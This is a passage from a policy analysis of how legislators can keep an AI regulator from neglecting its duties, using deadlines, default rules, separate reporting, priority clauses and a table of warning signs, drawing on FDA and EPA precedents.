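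The study compared rules with and without deadlines, but Congress does not set deadlines at random. It tends to set them for important rules, which might have moved faster anyway or been harder to write. R Street (2018), an American think tank, found a better record in a different sample. Agencies met just under half of Congress's deadlines from 1995 to 2014, but nearly 80% of those set by courts.

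The gap suggests that a deadline works better when someone can enforce it. But *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) explains that American courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses one. Some automatically order the agency to act, while others first weigh its reasons for the delay and its competing work. A drafter could remove this doubt by stating that courts must order action and by naming who can sue.

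Even duties to prevent mass casualties can go unmet for years. In 2008 Congress ordered a program to keep terrorists from obtaining ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be used to make explosives. Sylvester found that the program was still incomplete more than 15 years later.

A deadline also has to be realistic. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for the rules on licensing auditors, but the average federal rule in Gersen and O'Connell's data took 511 days. Even a rule finished 100 days faster than average would be more than seven months late.

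Gersen and O'Connell also warn that deadlines shift resources away from duties without deadlines. Rushing can also reduce quality. According to Harvard Magazine, a Harvard team led by Daniel Carpenter found that from 1993 to 2004 the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a new drug in the two months before its review deadline as at any other time. The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in those two months later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. These percentages represent only about 14 drugs and six or seven, respectively, and the approvals just before the deadline may have included more difficult cases.

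Agencies can also meet a deadline without finishing the work. The FDA's goal was to complete a review, so a letter listing an application's problems counted as much as an approval. GAO found that the share of standard applications approved in the first round of review fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. An AI agency might meet a deadline for reviewing safety frameworks by sending every developer a routine request for more information.

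### Default rules when an agency fails to act

A default rule takes effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline. American lawyers call this a "hammer provision". Congress used several in 1984, when it was frustrated with how slowly the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was regulating hazardous waste. For certain wastes, EPA had 32 months to decide whether companies could safely keep putting them in the ground. If it didn't decide in time, the law banned the practice.

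The threat of a ban gave companies a reason to want the agency to act, because they would lose a cheap disposal method if it didn't. Without such a default, the companies that would have to obey a new rule usually benefit from delay.

The waste law also allows a rough comparison of deadlines with and without a default. For wastes already on EPA's hazardous list, Congress set a schedule backed by default bans, and EPA issued the last major set of treatment standards on time in May 1990. For wastes added to the list later, EPA had six months to write standards but faced no automatic ban. It missed those deadlines, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. EPA did better when a default applied, but it also had more than five years for the earlier wastes. The law set at least 44 deadlines,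 according to Mastrodimos (2023), and meeting them may have left little time for the later wastes.

A 1990 food-labeling law used a milder default. If the FDA didn't issue final rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become binding. A case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the FDA put labeling at or near the top of its agenda and substantially met the deadline, which was unusual for the agency. But the FDA neglected other duties, left some decisions to junior staff and had too little time to settle some scientific questions.

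A default can also lock in a bad rule, and legislators have to agree on its content in advance. Sylvester thinks such agreement may often be impossible, and would rather have courts enforce ordinary deadlines.

For AI, what happens by default when an agency misses a deadline matters most. Suppose an agency has 90 days to review a developer's safety framework. If silence means approval, an understaffed agency will let every framework through. If the developer instead can't release its model until the agency responds, it will press Congress to fund the agency, but a safe model may sit unused because of a backlog. A less drastic default would require the developer to hire an outside auditor when the agency runs late.

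If a bill that preempts state laws kept state safety duties in force until the federal rules were ready, as AVERI wanted, those duties would also serve as a default. Companies that want a single national standard would then have a reason to want the federal agency to finish quickly.

### Separate public reporting

An agency that publishes one total for all its work can hide its neglect of a single duty. The FDA must report each year on its drug-fee program alone, including the program's spending and staff numbers. A separate performance report shows that the agency met or exceeded eight of its ten review goals in fiscal year 2025.

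Reporting takes little effort, but it helps only if someone reads the reports. R Street's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says* describes how Congress kept no list of the deadlines it had set. An AI law could require a named committee to hold a yearly hearing on the reported figures. Some details about dangerous models would have to stay secret, but the number of incident reports and the time taken to answer them would reveal little to an attacker.

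### A stated priority when duties conflict

A law with several targets can state which duty comes first when an agency can't carry out both. Two American court cases show what can happen without such a rule.

In 1991 a federal appeals court agreed that the FDA had missed its deadline for generic drug applications but refused to order it to catch up, because the judges did not want to rearrange the agency's priorities. In 2004 the Supreme Court rejected a suit by environmental groups to make the Bureau of Land Management protect wild land from off-road vehicles. The bureau had to manage its land for many uses, including recreation and wildlife, and the Court held that judges can compel only specific actions that the law requires.

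A priority clause therefore needs to name an action. "The agency shall give priority to catastrophic risk" would leave almost everything to the agency's director, whereas a court could enforce "The agency shall answer a report of a dangerous incident within three days, even if this delays other work." The narrower wording also protects people with discrimination complaints, because they have to wait only while staff deal with an incident.

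### Warning signs of neglect

Legislators can require the agency's yearly report to include the following counts. They should compare each count with earlier years and with counts for the agency's other duties, because a decline everywhere suggests a budget cut rather than neglect of one duty. The list omits the number of fines because a low number is ambiguous.

| Warning sign | What to count |
|---|---|
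| Managers are moving staff to other duties | Full-time staff on catastrophic risk, as a number and as a share of the agency |
| Reserved posts exist only on paper | Vacant posts, and the months each has been empty |
| Rules are late | Days past each statutory deadline |
| Nobody is reading what companies submit | Share of safety frameworks and audits that get a specific written response within 90 days |
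| Incident reports are piling up | Median days between a report and the agency's first question to the company |
| The agency waits for others to find problems | Inquiries it opened without a complaint, company report or news story |
| Its reviews miss violations | Possible violations that outside auditors find at companies the agency has already cleared |
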